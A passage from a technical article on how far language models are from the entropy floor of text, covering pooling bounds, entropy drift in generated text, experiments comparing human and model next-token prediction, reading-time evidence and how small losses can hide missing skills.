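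The floor for the 2026 pages is only 0.458 in the same unit. The difference is partly due to context, since the 1,024 tokens available on those pages amount to about 5,000 bytes. The text is different too, so we can't tell from the two floors how much each contributes.

Using the wrong floor would distort the result. Subtracting the long-context floor of 0.458 from Kimi-K2-Base's short-context loss would give a gap of 0.180 bits per byte, four times the correct figure. Most of that gap would be unpredictability that no model could remove with so little context.

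### Lower bounds without an estimate of the floor

Every valid loss on new text is at or above the floor $H$, apart from sampling error. So if model $r$ has a lower loss than model $q$ on the same text with the same context, then

$$L(q) - H \;\ge\; L(q) - L(r)$$

and $q$ is at least that far above the floor, wherever the floor is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is 0.113 nats per byte below Delphi-9.7B's, so Delphi's gap is at least 0.113. This is 87% of the 0.129 that the fitted floor implies, so for a model of this size the uncertain extrapolation adds little.

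Kimi-K2-Base is 0.0065 nats per byte above DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the 2026 pages. A difference this small could partly reflect the choice of 96 passages, or that models with different vocabularies reach the 1,024-token limit at different points. The method gives no lower bound on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's distance from the entropy floor on these pages, because no tested model did better.

The order of the two models reverses on the short educational sequences, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682 bits per byte and Kimi-K2-Base 0.638. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is therefore at least 0.044 bits per byte above the floor for that text. The argument is weaker here because FineWeb-Edu has been public since 2024, and if Kimi-K2-Base memorised some of the test pages in training, its loss is not a fair upper bound on the floor.

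#### Pooling several models

A better predictor need not be a larger model. One can often make it by pooling the predictions of several models, for example by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each token and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\big(q_1(y)\,q_2(y)\cdots q_S(y)\big)^{1/S}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the geometric means over all possible tokens, which is one if the models agree completely and less than one otherwise. Taking logarithms shows that the pool's score equals the average score of its members plus $\log Z$, which is zero or negative. The pool's score is therefore never worse than its members' average.

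Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The geometric means are 0.671 for the event and 0.224 for its absence, which sum to $Z = 0.894$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the pool's probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25. If the event happens, the models' losses are 0.105 and 0.693 nats, an average of 0.399, and the pool's loss is 0.288. If it does not happen, the models' average loss is 1.498 and the pool's is 1.386. The pool's loss is 0.112 nats lower than the average in both cases, which is $-\ln 0.894$. One can calculate this benefit from the models' disagreement, without knowing the outcome.

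The three Delphi-9.7B models differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that set a training run's random choices. Their average loss is 0.446 nats per byte and the pool's is 0.435, so the average Delphi model is at least 0.011 nats per byte above the floor. This lower bound is weak, at about a twelfth of the estimated gap.

#### Why pools miss most of the gap

Pooling removes only errors that differ between models. If all three Delphi models miss the same pattern, the pool misses it too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that pooling even an unlimited number of such models would improve the loss by only about 0.016 nats per byte, or 13% of the gap at the central floor.

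This share was about 9% for the smallest Delphi models, with 447 million parameters, and it also grew with size in the other families. Disagreement between models fell more slowly than the errors they have in common. The share grows with size for any assumed floor from 0.260 to 0.334, but it would shrink if the floor were zero. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters at the central floor, the share reaches 17% to 33% for the public families, so pooling would still not reveal most of the gap.

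Agreement between closely related models is even weaker evidence of their distance from the floor. In experiments with the byte-level models, the researchers branched off a second copy partway through training and trained it on the remaining data in a different order. According to their fitted formula, two copies that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models do. The researchers also tried rewarding a copy for disagreeing with the original. This multiplied the disagreement by 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the copies' own predictions worse, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

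On specialised text such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs, models' predictions could differ from each other several times more than they do on C4. The provable gap between the average model and the floor would be correspondingly larger there, so a model's distance from the floor on web prose is a poor guide to its distance on other material.

### Signs of a gap in generated text

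Loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. When the model writes, it must continue from its own tokens, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. If a model with no gap sampled each token from its predicted probabilities, its text would have the same statistics as the human source, so any reliable difference between the two is evidence of a gap. This test doesn't require an estimate of the floor either.

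#### Entropy that rises as a model writes

One such test compares a model's loss on human text with the average entropy of its predictions as it generates text. For a perfect model the two are equal. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy instead rose as the output got longer, in an older recurrent network and in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 19 base models of up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but entropy kept rising in the text they generated.

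On prose, the difference between entropy and loss shrank only slightly as models grew. It followed a power law in model size, with an exponent of about zero for two older model families and −0.13 for two newer ones. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the difference tenfold would take a ten-billion-fold increase in model size. The difference shrank faster on code, with exponents of −0.2 and −0.35.

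Cao and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which a generator's output becomes close to random once it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent $a$, the chance of producing such a token falls with the amount of training data $m$ as $m^{1/a-1}$. For prose, $a$ is about 1, so the chance barely falls. For their code dataset, $a$ is 1.5, so the chance falls as $m^{-1/3}$. The match with the measured exponents is encouraging, but it is based on only three datasets.

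A theorem from the 2019 paper shows how a model can have a small gap and still drift a lot. If the model's KL divergence from the true distribution is $\varepsilon$, its entropy at step $t$ can differ from its loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. This bound grows with the length of the text even if the gap $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

However, matching entropy and loss would not prove that the gap is zero, because they would also match for a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall token frequencies.

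#### Repetition over a whole story

Novels return to names, phrases and descriptions hundreds of pages later. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, measured this kind of reuse by counting repeated blocks of characters. The word "banana", for instance, contains five blocks of two letters (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are different, so there are two repetitions. From such counts at many block lengths $m$, Tanaka-Ishii estimated the effective number of different blocks, $S_m$, and fitted

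$$\log_2 S_m \propto m^{\beta}$$

A higher $\beta$ means variety grows faster with block length, so the text reuses less of what it has already established. The study compared 100 long stories from each of four OpenAI models with books of similar length from Project Gutenberg.

| Model | Average length (characters) | $\beta$, model's stories | $\beta$, books of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
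| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The books' average stayed around 0.4 at every length, while the two newest models were well above it. Such a difference could easily fail to show up in average loss, because distant text affects the prediction of relatively few tokens.

The comparison between the OpenAI models' stories and Gutenberg novels is weaker evidence about the gap than the drift in entropy. The models had gone through post-training, and the prompt asked for a long story in 20 parts. The stories may differ from the novels because of that training, the prompt, or a difference in style and period.

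#### The entropy of model output

Studies have found conflicting results on whether models write more predictable text than people. *Entropy in Large Language Models* collected essays from 18 models on subjects such as countries, mammals and European apples. It reported entropy estimates of 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word for the models' text, 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech. These figures are implausibly low for a per-word measure, and some of the estimates at the most random setting were negative. The shared prompt, "Write an essay about", may also have made the essays more alike.

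Studies using compression programs disagree on whether model text is easier to compress than human text. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that it was, and that the difference grew with the length of the text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested 200 samples with the common program gzip and found model text harder to compress, even though GPT-2 predicted it better, with a perplexity of 30 against 40 for human text. Gzip shortens text by replacing repeated strings, while GPT-2 predicts likely continuations, so a text with a wide vocabulary and conventional phrasing can be hard for gzip to compress but easy for GPT-2 to predict.

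Generation settings also affect the entropy of a model's text. Cao and colleagues found that making a model favour its likelier tokens lowered this entropy but raised the model's loss on human text. A model could have human-like entropy because two errors cancel, one that makes its text drift towards randomness and one that makes it too predictable. The entropy of a model's output therefore does not measure how far the model is from the entropy floor.

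### Why the strongest models are missing

The strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, have no published base-model loss on fresh text, so these comparisons omit them. Their base models may well predict the 2026 pages better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. If so, their losses would lower the upper limit on the floor and widen the proven gap for every open model. Some developers of open models also withhold base models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) notes that no base models are available for the larger sizes in the latest Qwen generations.

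Measuring the finished models would not solve the problem, because training after the base stage changes what their probabilities mean. *Information Capacity* (2025) found that this training makes models worse at predicting plain text, and Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the loss on human text while lowering the entropy of the models' own writing. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, base models also predicted human behaviour better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison, and the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew from one Qwen generation to the next.

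The coin that comes up heads with probability 0.2 shows why such a loss is hard to interpret. Suppose a base model has learned this probability exactly, and further training then rewards it for naming the likelier side until its probability for heads drops to 0.01. Its loss is now 0.618 bits above the floor, although it may have lost no information about the coin. In a real product, the gap combines such changes in how the model answers with information the model lacks, and the loss alone cannot separate them.

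*Information Capacity* points out that some developers add synthetic instruction data even to the first stage of training, so some published base-model losses may already include part of this effect. Of the model series in that study, only Seed-OSS includes a base model trained without such data, which has 36 billion parameters.

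## People against models at next-token prediction

The classic human experiments and the tests of language models used different texts, alphabets and context lengths, so their results cannot show whether people or models predict better. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, ran two tests that gave people and models the same passages. People predicted worse in both, even compared with models that were small for their time. Several widely repeated earlier figures had put people ahead.

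### Where the claims of human superiority came from

A 2020 presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for people. *Where is human level on text prediction*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that these numbers came from different texts. The models' figures are for the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection, and the human figure is for the One Billion Word Benchmark, a set of shuffled sentences. GPT-2's perplexity on that benchmark is about 42.

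The origin of the figure of 12 is a bigger problem than the mismatch. It comes from a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues in which people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) but did not predict any text. The researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score, then fitted a cubic curve relating this score to perplexity for their language models. The best of these models was a small recurrent network, and the researchers extended the curve far beyond it to obtain a "human" perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure mainly because of this extrapolation. Even a perfect curve would only give the perplexity of a model whose sentences pass for human, not how well a person predicts someone else's next word.

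OpenAI estimated, without citing a source, that humans have a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing single words from a broad context. GPT-3 scored 3.0 with no worked examples. LAMBADA includes only passages for which two people had independently supplied the right word. This selection guarantees good human results, so they are weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary text.

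*Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the writer Gwern, gives another estimate of what people can achieve at next-token prediction, roughly 0.7 bits per character. When a reader asked for the source, Gwern said the figure was a judgment based on older estimates, which included Shannon's 0.6, an extrapolated 0.8 and various upper bounds as low as 1.3. Gwern rounded down because the older studies used a few formal genres, gave people little practice, and included no passages designed to reward reasoning.

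These are fair reasons to think the studies underestimate how well people predict text, but nobody has measured human performance at 0.7 bits per character. Shannon's 0.6 is only a lower bound, and Cover and King's committee of bettors got no lower than 1.25.

### Mixing nats and bits

*Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's loss on web text at about 1.73. Next to a human figure of 0.7, this makes the model look more than twice as bad as a person. But the 1.73 is in nats per token. At four characters per token, it converts to

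$$\frac{1.73 \times 1.443}{4} = 0.62 \text{ bits per character}$$

which is below the 0.7 credited to people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made the same conversion and concluded that GPT-3 was probably already superhuman at prediction. Gwern maintained there that it was still well short of people.

The essay also mixes units when it compares GPT-2 with GPT-3. It gives GPT-2's loss as 3.3, the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, and concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the reduction was only 25%. A footnote gives a guess, based partly on the extrapolated perplexity of 12, that GPT-3 has about twice the error of a person. That would put people at a loss of 0.86, and by the footnote's calculation a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match them.

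| Predictor | Figure as given | Unit | Bits per character, at four characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 | bits per token | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | nats per token | 0.62 |
| People, main text of the essay | 0.7 | bits per character | 0.70 |
| People, footnote | 0.86 | nats per token | 0.31 |
| Cover and King's committee | 1.25 | bits per letter | 1.25 |

The essay's two figures for people differ by more than a factor of two in the same unit. The lower figure is half of Shannon's lower bound and a quarter of the betting committee's result, so the 2.2 million has no sound basis.

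The conversion doesn't prove that GPT-3 had overtaken people, because the 1.73 comes from a scaling formula for web text, while the bettors predicted the text of a biography.

### A guessing game on web text

For their first experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues built a website where people predicted text one token at a time, as a language model does. The 60 participants were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety lab where most of the work took place, and members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour. Each participant saw the start of a passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and entered the token that seemed most likely to come next. The site then revealed the correct token, and the participant guessed the one after it.

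The researchers measured top-1 accuracy, which is how often a predictor's single best guess is correct. They left out the 6.3% of positions where players could not enter the correct answer, such as a line break. Across 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, beat every player.

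Practice didn't help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracies were all between 26% and 32%. Some of the players were researchers with a professional interest in language models, so lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the low scores.

Memorisation could have given the models an unfair advantage, since GPT-Neo's training data, the Pile, may include some of the test pages. The researchers therefore compared its accuracy on Pile passages it had trained on and on held-out passages. GPT-Neo-125M scored 48.1% on the training passages and 48.3% on the held-out ones, and two larger models showed equally small differences. So memorisation probably contributed very little to the models' lead.

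Accuracy leaves out most of what a language model's loss measures. If a coin comes up tails 80% of the time, a predictor that gives tails a probability of 0.51 is as accurate as one that gives it 0.8, because both guess tails every time. But their losses are 0.98 and 0.72 bits per flip. People might be worse than models at naming the most likely token but still have a good sense of the probabilities, or the reverse. The second experiment was designed to measure how good that sense is.

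### Inferring human perplexity from pairs of tokens

Shlegeris and colleagues showed people a context of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players stated how likely each candidate was to be the real one. The study used two candidates because nobody can assign a probability to each of the about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary at every position, and asking only about the correct token would give away the answer.

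Let $h(y \mid c)$ be the probability a person gives to the correct token $y$ after the context $c$. A player who rates $y$ at 80% and the alternative $x$ at 20% considers $x$ a quarter as likely as $y$. This ratio is

$$r(x,y \mid c) = \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}$$

The person's probabilities for all tokens add up to one, so the ratios for all tokens, including $y$, add up to $1/h(y \mid c)$. With all 50,000 ratios, one could invert their sum to get the person's probability for $y$.

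Importance sampling estimates the sum from a few ratios. The researchers draw $n$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ from GPT-2's predictions, which mostly produces tokens with a realistic chance of coming next. They divide each ratio by GPT-2's probability $g$ for that token, because otherwise the tokens GPT-2 favours would count too often:

$$h(y \mid c) \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i,y \mid c)}{g(x_i \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

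The table shows why this works, using an invented vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Person's probability (hidden) | Ratio to correct token | GPT-2's probability | Ratio divided by GPT-2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Alternative A | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| Alternative B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Alternative C | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.50 |

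GPT-2 produces the correct token 40% of the time, A 30% of the time, and so on. Over many draws, the last column therefore averages $0.4 \times 2.5 + 0.3 \times 1.67 + 0.2 \times 1.25 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 2$. The inverse of this average is 0.5, which is the person's hidden probability for the correct token.

In practice the researchers estimated $h/g$, because its terms vary less when the person and GPT-2 roughly agree. Averaging over $N$ test positions gives the difference between the human loss $L_h$ and GPT-2's loss $L_G$:

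$$L_h - L_G \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(c,y)}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g(y \mid c)}{g(x_i \mid c)}\,r(x_i,y \mid c)\right)$$

The researchers then added GPT-2's known loss to get the human loss, which they converted to perplexity. The ratios at each position come from different players, so the method relies on the assumption that all players would assign the same probabilities.

#### A scoring rule for honest answers

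Players know that a language model generated the wrong candidate, and a clever player could exploit this. Suppose a player gives $x$ a probability of 0.3 and $y$ a probability of 0.1, and believes that GPT-2 gives them the same probabilities. The chance that $x$ is real and GPT-2 produced $y$ is proportional to $0.3 \times 0.1$, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to $0.1 \times 0.3$. The best answer is then 50%, which doesn't show that the player considers $x$ three times as likely as $y$.

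The researchers corrected for this by changing the rewards. A player who gives $x$ a probability of $p$ receives

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} g(x \mid c)\,\log p & \text{if } x \text{ is correct} \\ g(y \mid c)\,\log(1-p) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \end{cases}$$

In the player's expectation, the case where $x$ is correct now carries the weight $h(x)\,g(y) \times g(x)$, and the case where $y$ is correct carries $h(y)\,g(x) \times g(y)$. Both contain $g(x)\,g(y)$, which cancels, and the expected reward is highest at

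$$p^* = \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(x \mid c)+h(y \mid c)}$$

In the example, this is 75%, which gives the correct ratio of three to one. This holds whatever the player believes about GPT-2, since that belief also cancels out. The website adjusted the scores so that answering 50% earned zero, to make them easier to read.

#### The result

The experiment had 54 participants. Nineteen completed a set of 40 comparisons and eleven completed a set of 80, which gave 1,640 answers about 120 contexts. The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small. When the researchers repeated the calculation many times, each time leaving out a random half of the participants, people still did worse than the models, so a few weak participants can't explain the result.

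With only 120 contexts, the estimate is very imprecise. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is high but don't claim to know how high. The older betting experiments support this conclusion. At 4.5 characters per token, the committee's 1.25 bits per letter corresponds to a perplexity of about 49 per token, compared with about 29 for GPT-Neo-125M on held-out passages from the Pile.

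### Objections to the comparison

People do not normally read or think in tokens. A player may expect the right word but lose the point because they do not know whether GPT-2's vocabulary contains it whole or splits it. The website rejected entries that were not valid tokens, but this helped only partly. For the 2024 journal version, the researchers reanalysed the guessing game using only tokens that were complete words, 62% of the total. This narrowed the gap between people and models considerably. But the filter also removed many rare names, which usually span several tokens and which models predict better than people do, so part of the narrowing may be unrelated to tokenisation. In the perplexity experiment, keeping only the 84 contexts whose answer was a word did not change the conclusions.

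After the new analyses, one of the researchers said the original results were slightly overstated and was less sure that people are worse than GPT-2 small, but was still confident that people are much worse than the smallest models in practical use, which have over a billion parameters.

The perplexity estimate also depends on how well people express their confidence. A player who says 99% for the wrong token when 80% would have been reasonable contributes a ratio of 99 instead of 4. Some players found the scoring confusing, and Shlegeris and colleagues accept that poor calibration probably accounts for part of the high human perplexity. It can't explain the results of the guessing game, where players named one token and gave no probabilities. The finding that people have higher perplexity than models is therefore more credible than the measured size of the gap.

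Players could choose from only 11 answers: 1%, 99% and the multiples of ten between them. Someone who thought the correct token was a thousand times likelier than the alternative could record odds of only 99 to 1. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also rounded the models' answers to the same 11 levels. Even coarser rounding raised the models' perplexity significantly but hardly changed the players', which suggests that the players' finer distinctions contained little useful information. However, rounding the answers after the game cannot show how people would have done with a finer scale.

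The estimator has an error that favours people. A small sample usually misses the few rare tokens that contribute very large terms to the sum, so the estimated loss comes out too low. In tests on models whose true loss was known, estimates from about 40 samples per context were up to 0.5 bits per token too low, and the error was worst for a model very different from GPT-2 small. The human data had only about ten samples per context, so the error there could be larger. The true human loss is therefore probably higher than the estimate, though better calibration and a finer scale would lower it.

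Models have also read far more than any person. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) estimates that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. This is a strong objection to any claim that models learn language more efficiently than people, but it doesn't affect who predicts better now, because loss doesn't account for how much a predictor has read.

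A related complaint is that "superhuman" usually means better than the best specialists. Go programs were called superhuman after they beat people who had trained for years, but nobody has trained for years at predicting tokens. Five hours without much improvement is weak evidence about how well someone could predict tokens after a lifetime of practice. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might learn to beat models like GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that it is very unlikely anyone could beat substantially larger ones.

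The models in these experiments are also old. Pythia-410M, which has over three times as many parameters as GPT-Neo-125M, is at least 0.254 nats per byte above the entropy floor on the web pages from 2026. If a typical person would predict those pages no better than Pythia-410M, human performance would be a poor estimate of the floor.

### Whole words and pooled guesses

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, had people predict a transcribed half-hour podcast one whole word at a time, which avoids the problem of tokens. They divided its roughly 5,000 words into six segments and assigned 50 people to each. Participants typed their predictions, and the researchers corrected the spelling before scoring.

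The average participant predicted 28% of the words correctly. Always answering "the" would have scored 6%. GPT-2 got 36% right, so it beat the average participant, but by much less than GPT-3 beat the players on web text.

The 28% is the average accuracy of individuals, though Shlegeris and colleagues cite it as the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 people. The accuracy of the crowd's most common guess follows from other figures that Goldstein and colleagues report.

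| Outcome | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Crowd and GPT-2 both right | 27.6% |
| Only the crowd right | 9.2% |
| Only GPT-2 right | 8.4% |
| Both wrong | 54.7% |

The crowd predicted $27.6 + 9.2 = 36.8\%$ of the words correctly and GPT-2 predicted $27.6 + 8.4 = 36.0\%$, effectively a tie. Pooling helped here, as it did for Cover and King's bettors.

People saw at most the last ten words when making each prediction, although they had already heard or read the earlier parts of the story. GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 tokens. A crowd with the full transcript might have beaten GPT-2. But GPT-2 was already old when the study appeared, and one podcast is a narrow sample of English.

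The crowd's agreement also understated its accuracy. When more than 40% of participants gave the same word, that word was correct more than 95% of the time.

### Evidence from reading times

All the experiments so far asked people to predict deliberately. Skilled readers may have better expectations than they can put into words, so guessing games may understate how well they predict. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can use reading speed to study these expectations without asking for a guess.

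Researchers record how long readers spend on each word, either by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key to reveal the next word. They then test how well a model's log-probability for each word explains the reading times, while accounting for other influences such as the word's length and frequency. The log-probabilities improve the fit if readers tend to spend longer on words the model gives low probability.

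According to Oh and Linzen, models that predicted text better at first also explained reading times better, but from about 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. They reproduced both patterns on two datasets, one of stories and articles and the other of newspaper editorials. They argue that the newer models fit reading times worse because they predict text better than readers do.

They attribute this partly to long-term memory. Given the words "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers have never learned the fact or have forgotten it. In 2023, Oh and Schuler found that proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers, and that the difference was greater for larger models. They also found that models trained on only about two billion tokens explained reading times best.

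Models also benefit from better short-term memory. A transformer can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier without any decay, whereas people forget. When a passage repeats, large models give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People predict these words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would with perfect recall.

A model could fit reading times worse because it makes strange mistakes, so a worse fit alone would not show that models predict better than people. The misfit on names is more informative because the models assign higher probabilities to the correct words there. But reading times also depend on processes other than prediction. In "The old man the boat", for example, readers first take "man" as a noun and have to start again, and they slow down far more than the models' scores imply. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their memory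 explanation observational and preliminary, and they propose experiments that directly vary readers' knowledge and the distance between repetitions.

### What guesses leave out

*Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) tested whether people's guesses capture what readers expect. It compared GPT-2 small with the cloze task, in which many people each supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, and a word's probability is the share of people who give it. On four of six reading-time measures, GPT-2's probabilities explained the data better than the human guesses did, and adding the guesses to them brought no significant improvement. GPT-2 small is one of the older, weaker models, so this result is compatible with the decline that Oh and Linzen describe for later models.

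One reason is that there are too few guesses. The cloze datasets had roughly 40 to 90 answers per word. If readers expect a word one time in 200, a group of 40 will fail to mention it about 82% of the time, and its count will be zero, the same as for a word nobody would expect. When Nair and Oh drew only as many words from GPT-2's predictions as there were human answers, and used only the counts, GPT-2's advantage shrank. They also found support for two other explanations, that GPT-2 separates words with similar meanings and that it gives more accurate probabilities to rare words.

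This partly supports the objection that guessing games understate how well people predict text, because readers seem to have graded expectations that a single typed word does not reveal. It doesn't show how many bits those expectations would save, or that people could turn them into lower loss. A reading time measures how hard a word was to process, and we can't use it to recover the probabilities a reader gave to the other possible words.

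Models are also imperfect at predicting what people will guess in the cloze task. Jacobs and McCarthy (2020), in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, found that three models gave too little probability to the words people supplied, especially content words such as nouns and verbs.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. One sentence was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", which people most often completed with "hive", "swarm" or "bee". The larger models ranked people's answers more accurately, even though they fit reading times worse. But where 75% of people gave the same word, the best model gave it a probability of only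 about 25%.

Jacobs and Grobol treat this as miscalibration, but the mismatch is with people's guesses, and models are trained to predict the words that writers actually use. Suppose everyone believes one word has a 60% chance and another 40%. If everyone names the likelier word, it gets 100% of the answers, and a model that gives it 60% would look underconfident even though its prediction exactly matches what people believe. A model that had reached the entropy floor on real text could therefore still predict people's guesses badly.

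## Why a small loss can hide a missing skill

GPT-2 small predicted web text better than people did in the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, yet people write more coherent pages than GPT-2 does. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes typical lapses in model-written text, such as a person who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. Such a lapse can ruin a story but barely affects the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens and very few of them depend on who is alive.

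### How much a missing skill costs

Suppose a skill matters at a fraction $f$ of the characters in a text, and a model without it scores $c$ bits worse at each of them on average. The missing skill then raises the loss by

$$\Delta L = f \times c$$

Gwern's example is the pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't match pronouns to names gives "he" and "she" equal probability, so its loss on that word is one bit higher than that of a model certain of "she". Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is only about 0.014 bits per character (Gwern puts it at just under 0.02), even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once.

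Most sentences contain no such pronoun, so the average loss over a whole text is lower. For lapses like the one about the dead character, Gwern puts the loss at less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character. The table compares these losses with the loss from lacking a rarer, hypothetical skill that matters once in 50,000 characters (roughly 9,000 words). A model without that skill gives the correct token 1/32 of the probability it should, which adds five bits of loss at that token.

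| Missing skill | How often it matters | Cost each time (bits) | Effect on loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, in Gwern's sentence | Once in 73 characters | 1 | 0.014 |
| Pronouns, if they matter less often | Once in 1,000 characters | 1 | 0.001 |
| Invented rare skill | Once in 50,000 characters | 5 | 0.0001 |

The floor for the 2026 web pages is far too uncertain to show whether a model lacks the rare skill. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. That range is 0.106 bits per byte wide, about a thousand times the loss added by lacking the skill. Even if their central estimate is exactly right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's gap of 0.024 bits per byte could come from completely lacking more than 200 such skills.

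A small gap does rule out some missing skills, though. If the floor is at least 0.260 bits per byte, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is at most 0.106 bits per byte above it. The model therefore can't be missing a skill that is needed more than about once every 47 bytes and whose absence adds five bits each time. The gap limits only the product of how often a skill is needed and how many bits its absence adds, so the model could still lack important skills that are rarely needed.

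### Smooth loss and sudden skills

The same formula can explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow even if they acquire individual skills suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that prediction relies on many separate skills, which a model either has or lacks. They number the skills from most to least used, and let $p_k$ be the share of predictions that depend on skill $k$. If the average loss is $a$ where the model has the necessary skill and $b$ where it lacks it, a model with the first $n$ skills has a loss of

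$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the sum shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, so the loss approaches $a$ along the kind of curve scaling laws describe.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each, a network receives 100 bits and must output whether the number of ones in three fixed positions is odd or even. The positions differ between subtasks, and a label identifies the subtask. With the frequencies they chose, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. A network that can't do a subtask has to guess, which gives a loss of one bit on each of its examples. The average loss is therefore 0.35 bits higher if the network lacks the most common skill, but only 0.00006 bits higher if it lacks the rarest. During training, the loss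 on each subtask dropped suddenly, at different times, while the average declined smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in real text. Across about 10 million tokens from the Pile, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them depends on more than one skill. Most tokens had a loss near zero, and tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits dominated the average. These results fit the theory loosely, but they do not show that language divides into separate skills.

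If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, a skill ten times rarer requires ten times as much text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. If the text has too few examples of a skill, a model of any size will fail to learn it, and the missing skill will add very little to the loss.

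### Predicting and producing

Frequency is only part of the explanation for GPT-2, because predicting text also differs from writing it. A good predictor must give every plausible continuation a probability that matches how often writers use it, while a writer needs only one good continuation. A person who could finish a story well may still misjudge how likely each alternative is, and when predicting the text, they get no credit for thinking of a better sentence than the original.

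The loss can also be low for a model that writes badly. When researchers measure loss, the model always sees the real preceding text, even if it has just predicted the wrong word, so its mistakes don't build on each other as they do when it writes. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) discusses a common version of this concern. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%.

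This calculation suits a long sum better than a story, where many different words would be acceptable. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that such a model may have learned a good plan but failed to carry it out. In that case, a program that checks the model's output and backtracks after a mistake could recover the plan. They were more concerned that training on correct text could prevent a model from learning to plan at all.

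### A planning task with a shortcut

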